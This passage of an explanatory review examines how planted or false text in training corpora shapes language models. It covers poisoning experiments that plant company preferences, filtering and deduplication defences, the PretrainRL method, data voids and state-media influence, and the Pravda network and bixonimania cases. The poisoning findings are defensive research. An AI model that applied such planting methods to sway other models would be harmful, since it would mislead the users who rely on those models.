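Graf and colleagues also tested whether such text affects a model. They trained models with 65 million to 1.3 billion parameters on about 40 tokens per parameter, adding text that favoured one company over a rival, such as Boeing over Airbus. They then measured how often a model gave a statement favouring the promoted company a higher probability than the same statement with the names swapped. They report the planted text as a share of the corpus, but converting the shares to tokens reveals a pattern:

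| Parameters | Planted share | Planted tokens | Increase in preference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 65 million | 0.01% | 260,000 | 9.5 |
| 709 million | 0.001% | 284,000 | 11.1 |
| 65 million | 0.1% | 2.6 million | 18.6 |
| 709 million | 0.01% | 2.8 million | 17.6 |

Similar numbers of planted tokens had similar effects, even when their shares of the corpus differed tenfold. This is some of the better evidence for the exposure view outside backdoors. Ordinary web text presumably also compares Boeing with Airbus, and the larger corpus would contain about eleven times as much of that text, so on the balance view the effect should have dropped clearly. However, model size again grew with the corpus, which could hide dilution, and a preference between companies isn't a false fact.

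Instruction tuning on clean data then removed much of the effect. At a planted share of 0.1%, the increase fell from 18.6 to 7.4 points in the smallest model and from 19.0 to 2.6 in the largest. Unrelated training can evidently weaken a learned claim, at least as measured by answer probabilities. The honesty argument's assumption that later training leaves such claims unchanged is therefore too strong.

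### Filters, duplicates and rewritten text

Filtering by source works only if developers can identify where falsehoods come from. *TildeOpen LLM* (Bergmanis, Kronis and colleagues, 2026) describes a 30-billion-parameter model for 34 European languages. The developers blocked websites under EU sanctions, including the Pravda network, a large group of pro-Russian propaganda sites. They still found propaganda in the remaining Russian text, so they sorted that text into 200 topics and deleted the topics whose keywords concerned geopolitics, history, war or LGBT people. This removed about 5% of the Russian documents.

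A filter this broad also deletes accurate reporting, so there will be less Russian text to counter any false claims it misses on those subjects. The model's benchmarks cover grammar, reading comprehension and exam questions, so they don't measure whether filtering makes the model repeat fewer falsehoods.

If the exposure view is right, removing duplicates is a defence. Li, Haider and colleagues (2026), in *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries*, extracted 118 million state media articles from the FineWeb corpora, whose curators had removed duplicates within each crawl but not across crawls. Removing those as well would leave 58 million. Training on every crawl would therefore include each article about twice on average, and full deduplication would roughly halve the exposure count. But accurate articles are duplicated too, so the support ratio might hardly change, and deduplication would not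 remove any articles from a campaign that worded each one differently.

Developers can also create new variants by accident when they use a language model to rewrite web pages for more training text. Graf and colleagues found that such rewriting removed cruder kinds of poison, such as strings meant to trigger gibberish, but preserved about two-thirds of planted claims. One false page could become several with different wording, which a duplicate filter would miss.

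### Changing the competition between answers

A false claim that few documents support takes relatively few correct documents to outweigh. In C4, about 45 documents support magnet therapy for arthritis and two or three reject it, so roughly 400 more rebuttals would bring the support ratio down to 10%. For the vaccine–autism claim in Dolma, the same result would take more than 300,000 additional documents. A developer may not need to know that a false claim exists, because an accurate article about treatments for arthritis competes with it anyway.

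The evidence that this works is indirect. Tian and Rizoiu's bushfire model generated far fewer mentions of arson arrests after training on corrected posts than on false ones, but the corrections replaced the false posts in the training data instead of appearing alongside them.

PretrainRL lowers the probability of likely wrong answers directly. Liu and colleagues blame many errors on frequent facts that crowd out rare ones. If a corpus says that Brand A's shoes are red a thousand times as often as it says that Brand B's are blue, a model may learn to follow "shoes are" with "red" whatever the brand. They collect the answers that a model most often gives to each kind of question, pair each correct answer w with some of these wrong ones l, and train on

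loss = −ln σ(β[ln(p(w)/p₀(w)) − ln(p(l)/p₀(l))]) + λ × next-token loss on the correct text

Here p is the model's current probability and p₀ its probability before this training, σ is the S-shaped curve from the formula for recalling scholarly papers, and β and λ set the strength of each part. The first part shrinks when the correct answer becomes more likely relative to the wrong one. This can happen if the model makes the wrong answer less likely without learning the right one, so the method adds the ordinary next-token loss.

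| Training given to Qwen3-4B | Accuracy on PopQA |
|---|---|
| None | 13.1% |
| Comparison of right and wrong answers only | 9.7% |
| Next-token training only | 30.0% |
| Both (PretrainRL) | 37.7% |

Most of the gain came from training on the correct answers, and lowering the probability of the wrong ones added about eight points. PretrainRL raised the accuracy of the 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 from 19.4% to 63.4%. Qwen3-4B's scores fell moderately on two other tests, from 71.8% to 66.1% on BBH, a set of difficult reasoning tasks, and from 83.6% to 81.0% on school mathematics. Its score rose on a harder mathematics test.

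Liu and colleagues seem to have trained on the same question sets they used for scoring, repeating the PopQA questions three times. The results may therefore measure how well the models memorised the supplied answers more than how truthful they became. The method also relies on someone to supply the answers, and if one were false, PretrainRL would reinforce it and make the true answer less likely.

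Abstention requires less knowledge, because the developer only has to teach the model to decline when its confidence is low. Liu and colleagues object that such models can overuse "I don't know", and that declining hides a gap without filling it. For a question about drug doses, declining is still much better than guessing. The more serious limit is that abstention mainly removes guesses, not falsehoods the model is confident about. Common tests also discourage abstention by rewarding guesses. Alber and colleagues' knowledge-graph screen doesn't depend on the model's confidence, because it checks the statement itself, but it raises many false alarms.

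### Thinly documented topics

Michael Golebiewski and danah boyd studied people who exploited search terms that had almost no content. Data & Society's *Making Sense of Data Voids* recounts how Golebiewski came to call such gaps "data voids". On the balance view, a rare falsehood succeeds most easily where the training text has a void.

Whole languages can come close to being voids. Li and colleagues found that state media supplied 0.2% to 0.6% of the pages in English crawls, but 7.8% of the Belarusian pages and 17.8% of the Uyghur ones. State media includes independent broadcasters such as the BBC, but about 59% of the Uyghur state media pages came from outlets under government control, though text from those outlets isn't necessarily false.

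In English, the controlled outlets' share of state media pages rose from 39% in 2013 to 93% in 2025. Much of the final jump happened because independent publishers blocked web crawlers, an understandable decision that removes competing text but leaves the propaganda in place. These figures apply 2025 labels to every year. The classification of the US government's broadcasters changed in 2025, and with 2022 labels the share rose from 33% to 82%.

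There is also evidence that such text affects models through training. *State Media Control Influences Large Language Models* (Waight, Yang and colleagues, 2026) found close matches to Chinese state-coordinated media in 3.1 million documents, or 1.64% of the Chinese text in CulturaX, an open training corpus. Among documents that mentioned political leaders or institutions, the share reached 24%. Commercial models could complete 3% to 10% of distinctive phrases from these media, which suggests that they were trained on such text too.

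The team then trained Llama 2 13B further on these articles. After as few as 6,400 articles, its answers in Chinese were more favourable to the government than the original model's nearly 80% of the time. But the model saw these articles after pretraining, and the study measured how favourable the answers were, not whether they were false.

### Learned in training or found by search

Chatbots that search the web can repeat a falsehood that their training text never contained. This matters for defence because a corrected page or a blocked site can change a searched answer within days, while a claim in the model's weights stays until somebody trains the model again. The simplest way to find out where a falsehood came from is to ask the same question with search switched off. The date of the claim also helps, since a model can't have learned a claim that is newer than its training text.

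Retrieval, which puts relevant documents in the prompt, can correct falsehoods but can also introduce them. Li and colleagues asked four models, including GPT-4o, which country each of 251 disputed territories belongs to, and scored the English answers by agreement with Wikipedia. Supplying Wikipedia articles raised agreement in seven of eight comparisons, as expected when Wikipedia is also the answer key. Supplying state media lowered agreement in eight of sixteen comparisons and raised it in two. Supplying a mix of articles from all the countries that claimed a territory made answers more consistent across languages, but those answers agreed least with Wikipedia. Retrieval corrects a learned falsehood only if the retrieved documents are more accurate than the training text, and for a thinly documented topic both may come from the same few pages.

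The dispute over the Pravda network is largely about this distinction. Sadeghi (2025) reports in *AI and Data Voids* that ten leading chatbots repeated the network's false claims as fact a third of the time in a March 2025 test by NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation. One of these claims was that a Danish F-16 instructor, "Jepp Hansen", had been killed in Ukraine that January. Denmark's military said it had no such instructor. Sadeghi works for NewsGuard, which sells a product to counter this problem.

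*LLMs grooming or data voids?*, an audit from April 2025, found much less support for false claims. The researchers put 13 prompts based on Russian disinformation to four chatbots, four times from each of two cities, and only 21 of the 416 answers (5%) supported the false claim. Another 34 answers (8%) cited Pravda sites, but only four of those used the links to support disinformation. Nearly all the citations came from prompts about details that mainstream outlets hadn't covered. The researchers conclude that the chatbots were filling data voids, and that there is little evidence of "grooming", the deliberate seeding of falsehoods for AI systems to absorb.

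The gap between 33% and 5% comes at least partly from the choice of questions. The audit included widely debunked claims, and its researchers criticise NewsGuard for using obscure prompts, not publishing the full set, and counting even answers that flagged a claim as disinformation. But the audit's 416 answers came from only 13 prompts, which is a small sample of claims. Neither figure estimates how often ordinary users see propaganda.

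The two sides agree more about the mechanism than their conclusions suggest. Sadeghi also says that chatbots handle well-covered events reliably and fail on niche ones, and the audit's researchers accept that somebody can create a data void on purpose. A network that publishes tens of thousands of articles a week could be exploiting voids whether or not its owners intend to influence AI.

Neither study shows that a model learned Pravda's claims in training. When a chatbot links to a Pravda article, its software most likely found the page while answering, and the Jepp Hansen story was probably too recent to be in most models' training text. NewsGuard's May audit found that some chatbots had stopped citing Pravda sites but repeated the same stories from other unreliable sites, so blocking domains did not remove the claims from search results. Propaganda could still reach training text through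 Wikipedia, which increasingly cites the Pravda network as a legitimate source, according to The Soufan Center (2026).

The "bixonimania" hoax raises the same question. Smithsonian magazine's *Scientists Invented a Disease to Test Whether A.I. Knew It Was Fake* reports that Almira Osmanovic Thunström, a medical researcher at the University of Gothenburg, and her team published two blog posts and two fake preprints about the invented eye condition in early 2024, and that chatbots were describing it as real by April. Developers would have had only a few months to collect the text, train a model and release it, so search is the more likely explanation, though nobody has reported a test with search switched off.

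In Scientific American's *This researcher made up a disease to test AI. It failed miserably*, Osmanovic Thunström stresses Common Crawl's role in training but also mentions that chatbots take information from the live web. She had expected so few mentions of her invented disease, bixonimania, to have no effect. When she described only the symptoms, the chatbots suggested bixonimania last, after ruling out conditions such as allergies and conjunctivitis. There was plenty of competing text about the symptoms but none about the name.

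A peer-reviewed paper later cited one of the preprints as if the condition were real, which gave the claim a source that looked more reliable. Models trained since then may have learned about bixonimania from their training text, but that text probably also includes the many articles exposing the hoax.
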